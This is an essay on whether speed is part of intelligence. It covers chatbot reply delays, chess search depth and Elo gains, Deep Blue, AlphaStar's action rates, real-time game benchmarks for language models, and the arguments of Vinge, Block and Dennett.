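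The difficulty of the task may also explain why a 20-second wait did not hurt ratings in Tan and colleagues' experiment but hurt them considerably in *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025), which showed 214 students a video of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot. With no sign that the chatbot was typing, satisfaction averaged 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies, 5.62 for replies after 5 seconds and 4.40 for replies after 20 seconds. A booking consists of many short, simple exchanges, so 20 seconds for each one is hard to justify. Showing animated dots during the 20-second waits raised satisfaction to 5.45, which suggests that people minded the lack of any sign of activity more than the wait itself.

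A short delay can also suit the situation. In a second video by Kim and colleagues, an angry customer complained to a chatbot about unexpected charges. When the chatbot replied sympathetically, a moderate delay made students more willing to use it, perhaps because instant sympathy seems automatic.

People have much less patience in spoken conversation, because the gaps between human speakers usually last less than a second. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, each replying after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. As their favourite, 31 people chose a character with a 1.5-second delay, and 33 chose one with a 6.5-second delay as their least favourite. If people had chosen at random, about 18 would have picked each delay.

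When the characters waited in silence, people also rated them less competent after a 6.5-second delay than after a 1.5-second delay. Characters that touched their chins and said something like "Hmm, let's see" seemed to respond sooner, but Maslych and colleagues found no clear evidence that they seemed more competent. Because the system could not reply much faster than 1.5 seconds, they could not test whether people would have liked a faster character more.

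People's expectations also depend on the machines they have used before. In a laboratory experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a chatbot answered questions about mobile phone plans either instantly or after a couple of seconds. The pause made people who had never used a chatbot feel more human contact, and made those who had used one feel less. Tan and colleagues think that people may likewise stop seeing fast answers as shallow once they are used to faster models. If so, a pause like the one Turing imagined would gradually stop suggesting thought.

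## How much skill does extra computing speed buy a simple program?

A chess program plays better when it gets more time or a faster computer, whereas a pause can make a chatbot's reply seem more thoughtful without changing its words. Chess is useful for measuring this improvement because traditional chess programs use a simple method, and researchers can run the same program at many speeds and count its wins. The rules also give both players the same amount of time, unlike the rules of games that continue while a player thinks.

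### How a chess program looks ahead

The traditional method combines a scoring formula with a search. The formula scores a position, for example by adding up the program's pieces, with 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn, and subtracting the opponent's total. The search lists every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on to a fixed depth, which programmers count in half-moves (one move by one player). The program scores the final positions and works backwards, keeping the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, because a good opponent would choose that line.

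Suppose the program looks two half-moves ahead and can take a pawn with its queen. Most replies leave it a pawn up, for a score of +1, but one reply captures the queen, for a score of −8. A quiet move scores 0 whatever the opponent does. The program assumes the opponent will choose the best reply, so it scores the capture −8 and plays the quiet move. It avoids the trap without having a rule about traps. People disagree about whether such a search counts as intelligence.

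A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two half-moves ahead means scoring about 900 positions, four means 810,000, and six means about 730 million. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. If the program has scored a quiet move at 0 and then finds that a pawn capture would let the opponent take its queen, it can skip all the other replies to the capture, since that move is already worse. When the program examines the best moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about the square root of 30, between 5 and 6.

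The work still grows exponentially with search depth. If each half-move multiplies the work by b, then searching d half-moves takes about b^d steps, and a machine k times faster can search log k / log b half-moves deeper in the same time. With b = 6, a machine 100 times faster searches about 2.6 half-moves deeper. Doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a half-move, and a machine a million times faster gains fewer than eight.

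### What an extra half-move is worth

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points each will score in a match, with a draw counting as half a win. A 100-point lead predicts 64%, a 200-point lead predicts 76%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%.

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson had copies of Belle, then the world champion chess program, play each other, varying only how many half-moves ahead each copy searched. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra half-move added an average of 246 rating points in Thompson's first experiment and 217 in his second. Four later programs gained between 195 and 232. If each extra half-move takes six times as much computation, these gains equal 75 to 95 points per doubling of speed. Two experiments that varied time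 or speed directly found somewhat larger gains of 109 and 156 points per doubling. Under the same sixfold assumption, at 217 points per half-move, a machine 100 times faster would gain about 560 points and score 96% against the slower one.

The early measurements are rough, because many of the matches had only 16 or 20 games. Heinz's formula shows that a score of 75% in 20 games is compatible with a true strength anywhere from 56% to 94%. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games to reveal diminishing returns, and played 14,650 games between versions of a commercial program, Fritz 6. Searching a seventh half-move ahead added 169 rating points, a ninth added 118 and a twelfth added 84. As depth increased, draws rose from 31% to 52% of games, mostly in place of wins, while the deeper version's share of losses stayed about the same. One likely reason is that both versions make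 fewer mistakes at greater depths, so the deeper one has fewer to exploit.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, found that the gains from extra computing speed declined much more sharply for Stockfish 8, a far stronger program. Its rating was 1903 when it examined about 4,300 positions per move. Examining sixteen times as many raised the rating by 899 points, but a sixteenfold increase from 1.1 million positions to 17.5 million added only 97. Some of these matches had only 100 games, so the individual steps are noisy, but the overall trend is clear.

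Games between versions of one program also exaggerate the gains. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* points out that Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 when Stockfish's developers tested versions against each other, but only 379 points ahead on a list that compares many programs. Belle might also have gained less from its extra half-moves against other opponents.

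### Deep Blue and the move that puzzled Kasparov

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It used the same basic method and evaluated about 200 million positions per second (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). Each of its roughly 500 special chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so in principle they could have searched about a billion in total. Part of the shortfall was probably because a pruned search is hard to divide among chips, since the result in one branch often determines which other branches the program can skip.

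IBM made the machine faster, but it also hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time on its chess knowledge. The chip's designer called speed "secondary", though still important (Hsu, 1999, in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*).

In a popular story about Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, he mistook a bug for intelligence. Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing. It had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second it switched to a very bad one, and its team resigned. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, later said that a bug had made it play a random move. Andy Boyd recounts that the writer Nate Silver argued Kasparov took the move as "a sign of superior intelligence" and lost confidence.

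Campbell's account of the bug is first-hand, but its effect on Kasparov is a guess. In the radio programme *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell offered a theory that Kasparov overestimated the machine in the next game, but added, "I don't know if this is true or not". Kasparov replied through his aide, Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and the move had no effect on him. An article by Klint Finley quotes a grandmaster who praised a refined move of "defending while ahead" that had upset Kasparov. That was almost certainly a different move, because Deep Blue was losing when the bug occurred.

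Schaeffer and Plaat report that Kasparov said soon after the match that game 2 "left a scar in my memory". In that game, Deep Blue chose a bishop move that gave him no counterplay over a queen move that would have won material. Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" in its play and suggested that people might have been choosing the moves. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the choice more simply. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, and the longer search showed that the queen move would give Kasparov too much in return. If searching each additional half-move takes six times as much computation, searching for five times as long adds about 0.9 of a half-move of depth.

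Later in the same game, Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let Kasparov force a draw. The draw was a few half-moves deeper than Deep Blue could search. Kasparov missed it too and resigned. According to Greengard, Kasparov did not believe that a computer playing so well would allow a draw. So he probably did overestimate Deep Blue's understanding, but he did so because of a strong move that it found through a long search.

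### Better programs on slower computers

Deep Blue needed special hardware because its software was simple by later standards. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still match Kasparov if it ran Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Hippke first estimated that a home computer from 1994 would be fast enough. In 2021 Hippke repeated the estimate using Stockfish's measured speed on old machines and got 1997 instead. Home computers running the software of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006. This delay is an example of "hardware overhang", in which computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has yet written software good enough to do it.

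Hippke's measurements suggest that even 1997 may be too late. Stockfish 8 was rated 2977, well above Kasparov's rating, when it examined about 137,000 positions per move. A 1995 Pentium could run it at 6,200 positions per second, or about 1.1 million in the three minutes that Deep Blue usually took per move, while Deep Blue examined about 36 billion in that time. These comparisons are loose, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents, and old computers had little memory. Even so, better software had reduced the number of positions needed for world-class play by a factor of many thousands.

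Over a shorter period, speed and software contributed more equally. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer became about eight times faster in those years, which would have closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which of the two rating differences one uses. Hippke tested only very fast games but expects the result to hold for slower ones.

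Hardware and software also depend on each other, since some of the better methods became practical only because computers got faster. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor. Larger networks may not run on such machines at all, and training them takes far more computation than running them.

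### Training in place of search

A program can also do much of its computing before the game begins. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses this output to find better moves, and training then teaches the network to suggest those moves itself. After many games against itself, the network plays well with much less search.

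*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method. On the largest board, nine by nine cells, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Training happens once, while search is repeated at every move. At this ratio, the extra training reduces total computation if the program would otherwise use more than about ten times as much computation for playing as for its original training.

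Networks with twice as much training computation as their opponents won about two-thirds of their Hex games. Jones notes that the same odds arise when two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. A program with more computation may simply have more strategies to choose from, but Jones thinks the match could be a coincidence. Once a program played Hex perfectly, more computation could not improve its play.

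Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) went further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* by removing search from play. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations and had it play the move with the highest prediction. In fast online games it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, or that the two groups' ratings are not comparable.

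They also ran a tournament in which the best versions without search were still far behind those with it:

| | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

The network does not search when it plays, but its skill comes from a great deal of searching by Stockfish. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion moves, or about 24 years of computing on a single machine. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. With several winning moves available and no plan, it could switch from one winning method to another without completing either, so the researchers had Stockfish step in at that stage.

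More recent networks may need less search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network as playing at grandmaster level from a single forward pass. But the match it reports, five wins against a player rated a little over 2100, is too easy a test to confirm that. The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

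Developers of language models face a similar choice between training a better model and letting the model compute for longer before it answers. With the second option, called test-time scaling, the model can write out more working, make several attempts, or search through partial solutions and check them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

By April 2026, longer reasoning had not made up for language models' lack of specialised chess training. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. It rated OpenAI's o3, the winner of a 2025 exhibition tournament between AI models, as the best of them. Ruoss and colleagues' network writes out no reasoning, yet it plays at grandmaster level against people. Extra computation helps more when each step is good, and a language model's written analysis of a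 position can contain mistakes that a longer analysis builds on.

### Does exponential cost make speed worthless?

Extra speed can be worth having even if each half-move takes six times as much computation as the last. Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that chess and Go become much harder as the search deepens, yet computers surpassed people at both. Branwen is replying to a broader argument about AI, made in similar forms by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, that many important problems become so much harder as they grow that even a far more powerful machine could solve only slightly larger ones.

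Gwern argues that the discouraging results usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, while a good approximation is often enough. Finding the shortest route through many cities can take an impossible amount of computation, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Even when the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, there can be large differences between machines, because one may do each step much faster and its owner can often buy more hardware.

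Gwern's other main point is that a modest advantage can decide a contest, especially when it applies repeatedly. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016, Komodo, was rated 3358. With that difference, Komodo's expected score is 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The calculation ignores draws, which are common at that level, but a longer match would still favor the stronger player more.

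Extra speed is useful, at least in contests. If a hundredfold increase in speed lets a player see 2.6 half-moves further than an opponent, that player will usually win, even though neither sees very far. The same increase helps much less in determining whether a position is a forced win 30 half-moves away.

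## Can fast reactions beat better judgement?

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but the situation on a road or in a fast video game keeps changing. In those settings, a mediocre decision made quickly can do better than a good one made too late. Experiments with live games show that this happens often, but also that speed helps little if a program chooses badly.

### The world moves before the action lands

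Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express the difference in a formula. Suppose a program observes its surroundings at time t and takes Δ seconds to choose an action. In an ordinary test, its score depends on how well the action suits what it observed at time t. In a live test, each action earns

R(action | E at time t + Δ),

where E is the state of the environment and R is the reward. The action may have been right for the state at time t, but it earns whatever it is worth in the state at t + Δ. The longer the program thinks, the more the two states can differ.

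*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake around a board. The snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds. An AI model chose to turn left, which was safe at the time, but it took 824 milliseconds to respond. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the turn led it into a deadly piece of decoy food.

A response within 667 milliseconds could have saved the snake, but one within 100 milliseconds would have been no better, because the snake cannot turn between squares. A faster response therefore helps only if the action takes effect sooner. Kang and colleagues found a similar limit of about 200 milliseconds in the fighting game Street Fighter, because a character needs that long to complete a move.

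### AlphaStar's bursts of speed

The best-known dispute over speed and judgement concerns AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Without taking turns, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Professionals give hundreds of commands a minute by mouse and keyboard. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to nil.

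When DeepMind announced these results in January (*AlphaStar*, 2019), it attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind had also limited its rate to 600 actions a minute over any five seconds and 300 over any full minute.

However, an average shows little about speed at the moments that matter. A player who does nothing for 50 seconds and then gives 500 orders a minute for ten seconds averages only 83 a minute. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined the recorded games and found that AlphaStar did something like this. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and he averaged 270. MaNa's fastest five seconds, at 615 actions a minute, came early in the game,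 when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds, at 495, came in a battle that probably decided the game. It used them to move its units out of danger, concentrate fire on the weakest enemies and disable others.

Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's play with 15 tournament games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat, partly by holding down a key to repeat an order. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and Korzekwa found no peak clearly above 400 to 450 after discounting redundant clicks and orders to the base. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar peaked at about 500 or more in combat in every game it won against MaNa, and it never misplaced a click.

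Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but considered the question harder than many critics did. Someone has to judge which actions belong to a battle, and Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, did this by eye. DeepMind added five days after its announcement that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

In its ten wins, AlphaStar saw the whole visible map at once, whereas people have to move a camera around it. DeepMind also cited a new version that had to move a camera and became almost as strong in the company's internal ratings. But those ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, so they don't measure how much the system's speed helped against people. MaNa beat the camera version in a live match by exploiting its poor handling of its units, although that version had trained for only seven days.

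### A slower AlphaStar and faster bots

Later in 2019 DeepMind entered a new version in StarCraft's public online rankings under tighter limits, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The program could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to view the game through a camera. One of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the limit is hard to compare with human rates. The program ranked above 99.8% of active players in Europe. In DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), TLO, who had helped to set the limits, said that its control was precise but "doesn't feel superhuman".

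AlphaStar could therefore beat nearly everyone without its earlier bursts. It is less clear whether it could still beat professionals. A month before the final results, Korzekwa looked at games that players believed they had played against it. It peaked at only about 380 actions a minute, outside combat. Korzekwa estimated that it would not have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO. It also made mistakes that skilled people almost never make, such as trapping itself in its base with its own buildings. Its earlier speed may have made up for such weaknesses, but this is uncertain because DeepMind also changed the camera, the maps and the training at the same time.

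Even the slower version kept some advantage in speed. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, counted only effective actions, leaving out clicks that change nothing. Playing as Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, AlphaStar made 182 effective actions a minute to its opponents' 154, although the opponents made more actions in total. Without camera movements, which people need more often, the gap grew to 124 against 78. People also need time to move a mouse, and they sometimes select the wrong unit when several overlap.

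Speed alone, however, was not enough to beat professionals at StarCraft. Older bots, which mostly follow rules written by programmers, can make tens of thousands of actions a minute and control every unit separately, but Vinyals and colleagues report that none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. Superhuman control can win a battle against a somewhat larger army, but it cannot make up for building the wrong army or failing to respond to an opponent's plan. AlphaStar combined speed with strategy it had learned from 971,000 human games and many more against itself.

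Vinyals and colleagues also varied the limit on actions in a smaller experiment. Lowering it made AlphaStar much weaker, but raising it made AlphaStar weaker too. They suggest that a program with more actions available may focus on perfecting its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the experiment shows how speed affects learning, but not that a fully trained program would play worse if it could suddenly act faster.

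### The same games, paused and live

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of delay more directly by having AI models play the same games with and without a running clock. Their test, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six games. Three of the games are Mario, Snake and Tetris. In the other three, the player runs along a path and dodges obstacles (Temple), flies a plane and shoots (River), or flaps through gaps between pipes (Bird).

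The models receive a written description of the game and a list of legal actions. In the live version, the game continues while a model chooses an action, and the model's last command continues to apply. In the paused version, the game stops until the model responds. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

The main comparison is between two very different models. GPT-6.1-sol, from OpenAI, reasons in words before it answers and took an average of 19 seconds per response. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, writes no reasoning. It rates the available options in a single forward pass and took about half a second. Each score below is an average over ten tasks that the researchers kept for the final test:

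| | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 29.31 | 6.20 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 39.65 | 0.12 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 26.65 | 0.00 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 25.70 | 0.63 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 41.59 | 0.10 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 6.93 | 2.00 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol made better choices than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused to let it respond. When the games ran in real time, it lost to Jev in all six and scored only about 3% of what it had scored with pauses. In Snake, its median response took 14 seconds, long enough for the snake to move 21 squares.

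Jev also lost about half its score when the games ran in real time, so half a second was still too slow for much of the play. Its average fell further, to 10.9 at 1.5 times normal live speed and 6.6 at double speed. Scores in Bird fell less than in most games at moderate speeds, perhaps because the player chooses a whole schedule of flaps in advance.

Speed did not make a model good at the games, though. Pan and colleagues tested 13 models live, and the best, StartLux 27B, scored only 16.62. It took 0.82 seconds per response, longer than most of the other fast models. The fastest, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42. The ten models that answered in less than a second scored between 1.65 and 16.62, so most of the differences between them must come from something other than speed.

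In the game Snake, the effects of speed and judgement can be hard to separate. StartLux 27B typically took 0.86 seconds to respond, longer than the snake took to move one square, and scored 2.35. A smaller version of the model took 0.24 seconds and scored 21.53. The larger model later scored 19.53 with better instructions, so much of its initial problem was failing to adapt its play to the delay, rather than the delay itself.

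### Slow thinking before the game

Those instructions came from GPT-6.1-sol. Pan and colleagues used this slow model to teach Jev between games, when speed didn't matter, and let Jev play alone.

Jev first played ten practice tasks in a game. GPT-6.1-sol studied its failures, returned to saved moments, and tried other actions with the game paused or slowed down. It then wrote short rules for Jev, which tried them at full speed so that GPT-6.1-sol could revise them. The researchers adopted the rules only if Jev scored higher with them on ten separate tasks. They repeated this process once. One rule for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. A rule for Snake was to keep an escape route open instead of following food into a dead end.

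The adopted rules raised Jev's average live score from 13.51 to 24.19 and improved its play in every game. Practice seems to have been essential. After one round, rules based only on reading about Jev's failures left the average at 13.08, while the full method raised it to 19.35. But the researchers did not give each method the same amount of practice, so the comparison is not exact.

The rules also helped models that had played no part in developing them. StartLux 4B's overall score rose from 12.22 to 25.05, although most of the gain came from Temple, where it went from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple.

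This resembles the way a chess network learns from searches made before the game, except that Jev's network did not change and only its written advice improved. A slow thinker can contribute to a fast contest if it can foresee what will matter. The method also needs a game that the teacher can stop and replay, which is rarely possible with a real car or a real opponent. Even with the advice, Jev's live score was well below GPT-6.1-sol's paused average of 43.9.

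### How much judgement to trade for speed

Engineers often have to choose between a smaller model that answers sooner and a larger one that answers better. Kang and colleagues tested this choice with models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They also made each model faster by storing some of its numbers in 4 bits instead of 8, though this rounding can make its decisions worse.

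In Street Fighter, the best model was a fairly small one that took about 195 milliseconds to respond. In a simulation of rapid stock trading, the best was the largest, which took 713 milliseconds:

| | Model | Time per response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion parameters | 142 ms | −1.25 rating |
| | 3 billion, partly in 4 bits | 195 ms | 5.99 rating |
| | 7 billion, partly in 4 bits | 354 ms | 2.33 rating |
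| Trading | 7 billion, partly in 4 bits | 386 ms | −7.25% a day |
| | 14 billion, partly in 4 bits | 713 ms | 26.52% a day |
| | 14 billion, 16 bits throughout | 1,302 ms | 17.20% a day |

The smallest model in the fighting game was the fastest but still did badly. The 7-billion-parameter model lost money even though it traded much sooner than the larger one. Kang and colleagues point out that acting faster may only speed up a bad trader's losses.

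Compression produced a similar pattern within a single model. In Street Fighter, the 3-billion-parameter model won 72.5% of its matches against the uncompressed version when it used 8 bits throughout. It won 80% with 30% of its layers in 4 bits, but only 12.5% with 60% of them in 4 bits, even though it ran faster still. The exact peak is uncertain, because each result comes from about 40 matches and the best two settings differ by only one win, but the drop at higher compression is much too large to be due to chance.

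The trading results are less reliable. They come from Nvidia and Amazon prices on one day in August 2024. The simulation also gives faster traders better prices by a simple rule, which fixes how much speed is worth before any model trades. A return of 26% in a day is therefore not evidence of what the model would earn in a real market. The test does show that the same family of models can need quite different balances of speed and quality in two tasks where both matter.

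### Good single decisions and long tasks

Fast models look much better when each decision stands alone. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the same questions, such as whether a message was a phishing attempt or a software patch fixed a fault. On questions outside agents' tasks, Jev answered 72.6% correctly, taking about 0.3 seconds each. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's quicker language models, answered 71.2% correctly in 1.3 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering, got 81.1% right but took 2.3 seconds.

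The benchmark also contains 138 environments, including web shopping, programming, robotics and driving, in which a model has to make a series of decisions. Accuracy on single decisions predicted success on these longer tasks poorly. Jev and two other models each chose correctly on 67.8% of single steps, but Jev completed 17.4% of the longer tasks and the other two completed 26.5% and 5.7%.

Mistakes may build up, because one bad action changes every situation that follows. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step succeeds in 36% of attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time succeeds in 67%. Recorded single steps also cannot show how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

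This does not mean that long tasks require slow thinking. The most successful model, Gemma-4-31B, answered in a single forward pass, without written reasoning, and completed 32.9% of them. It was a large model, whereas the four smallest fast decision models completed at most 3.1%. Chen and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 5.5 or the other slow, highly accurate models on the long tasks, so they could not test whether reasoning would have helped more.

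In some environments, such as Doom, driving and drone flight, the world keeps moving while the model decides. The software measures each model's typical latency beforehand, then advances the simulation by that amount for every decision while the previous action continues. Each model's delay is therefore constant, and network slowdowns during a run do not affect it. However, the overall success rates combine very different environments and do not show how much any model gained from its speed.

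### Stopping the clock

RealtimeBench offers a simple test of whether a fast system has better judgement. The test compares the system's advantage in live play with its advantage when the clock stops during each decision. Jev led GPT-6.1-sol by 12 points live but trailed it by 15.5 when the games paused, so its lead came entirely from answering sooner. River was the exception. Jev stayed 3.6 points ahead there even when the game paused, but over ten tasks that difference could easily be chance.

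The AlphaStar matches had no such comparison. Limiting actions is a weaker test because it reduces one advantage of speed but leaves others, such as instant and accurate mouse movements. Slowing the game down for both sides would have given MaNa time to control his units more precisely and shown more clearly which player had the better plans.

Pausing a game between actions can also change what it tests. StarCraft was designed for players with limited attention, so part of the skill is deciding what to neglect. A player with unlimited time for each action would never have to make that choice. Doing well in a paused game shows that a model can choose good actions, but not that it can judge which decisions to spend time on.

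A pause also doesn't remove every benefit of speed. A fast system can react sooner, but it can also use the time it saves to think more, as a chess program does when it searches deeper on a faster computer. The paused games removed the penalty for a late response, but GPT-6.1-sol still had its 19 seconds of reasoning and Jev still had only a single quick pass. Comparing their judgement under equal conditions would also require deciding whether to give both the same number of seconds, the same amount of computation, or as much of either as each can use.

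## Is speed part of intelligence?

Giving two systems the same time limit on a test favours the faster one, so deciding whether to set a limit means deciding whether speed is part of intelligence or a separate advantage. That depends partly on what "intelligence" means. People often use the word for how capable a mind is, as when they call one person brighter than another. Philosophers also use it for the ability to think at all, and speed might matter to only one of these.

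### A very fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a well-known reason to think that speed alone does not make a mind more capable. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human's but faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in some deeper way.

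Vinge thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous. If a prisoner thought a million times faster than the guards, every minute of the guards' time would give the prisoner almost two years to plan an escape. But speed only gives the prisoner more time to use an existing ability to plan.

The dog example appeals to intuition, but there is a good reason to accept it. Extra thinking time helps a mind only if it can use that time to make progress. Deep Blue could, by searching. A chess program that scored only the position after each of its own moves would choose the same bad moves on a faster chip, just sooner.

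Natural selection complicates Vinge's dog example. Natural selection has no mind, and Vinge thinks people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than it can, yet it produced eyes and wings because successful changes persist and later ones build on them. A dog that could record what it learned and build on it for a thousand years might get further than Vinge expected. Vinge allows for something like this, adding that a cleverly rewired dog mind might behave differently at high speed.

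### Good answers from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described an imaginary machine that gives good answers without thinking. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from that conversation. Each time the interrogator replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

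The machine could pass an hour of Turing's typed questioning, now called the Turing test. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. That person may play brilliant games without understanding chess.

The machine could also be fast. If the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, it can find each reply by following one branch. If Block is right about the machine, quick, sensible answers are not proof of thought. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

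One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains why a program's size might matter. A program small enough to exist could not store a reply to everything, so it would have to work out its replies. To explain how it did this, we would have to suppose that it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason, as we expect of a mind. On this view, the resources a procedure needs are evidence of whether it understands.

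Aaronson, a computer scientist, credits this argument to earlier writers and is "reluctant to take a position" on it. He claims only that, because a finite table could pass the test in principle, anyone who thinks computers can never pass it has to argue that they would need too much time, memory or program code.

The argument is also about efficiency more than speed. With Block's numbers, each extra sentence makes the table 10^15 times larger, so a computer with a million times the speed and memory could not handle even one more. A program that works out its replies may need only modestly more resources for a longer conversation, and it keeps this advantage even on a slow computer.

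Šekrst and Skansi (2021) argue in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* that a mind seems to need efficient computation to handle some problems, but that efficient computation is not enough to make a system conscious. An ordinary computer, for example, multiplies ten-digit numbers quickly without being conscious. They add that slow computation does not show that a system lacks consciousness.

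Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one imaginable exception is enough to refute it. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that replies count only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that anyone who accepts this amendment concedes his main point, that what happens inside the system matters.

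He also found the amendment ambiguous. If it means delaying the explosion long enough to pass the test, a trimmed version of the table might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks. Block's reply succeeds against the definition, but it gives little reason to suspect that a real machine uses such a table, because a full one would not fit in the universe.

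### Too slow for the world

Dennett (1987) makes the strongest case for counting speed as part of intelligence. *Fast Thinking* argues that a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex its brain. Suppose two machines run the same program, but one runs it a million times more slowly. If the fast machine takes half a second to decide to step out of the road, the slow one takes nearly six days. Dennett thinks we could reasonably call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one a mind.

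Only relative speed matters in Dennett's argument. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Dennett also denies that a mind appears when computation passes some critical speed. His argument therefore explains why a mind needs to keep up with its surroundings, but it does not imply that a mind running ten times faster than necessary is ten times as intelligent.

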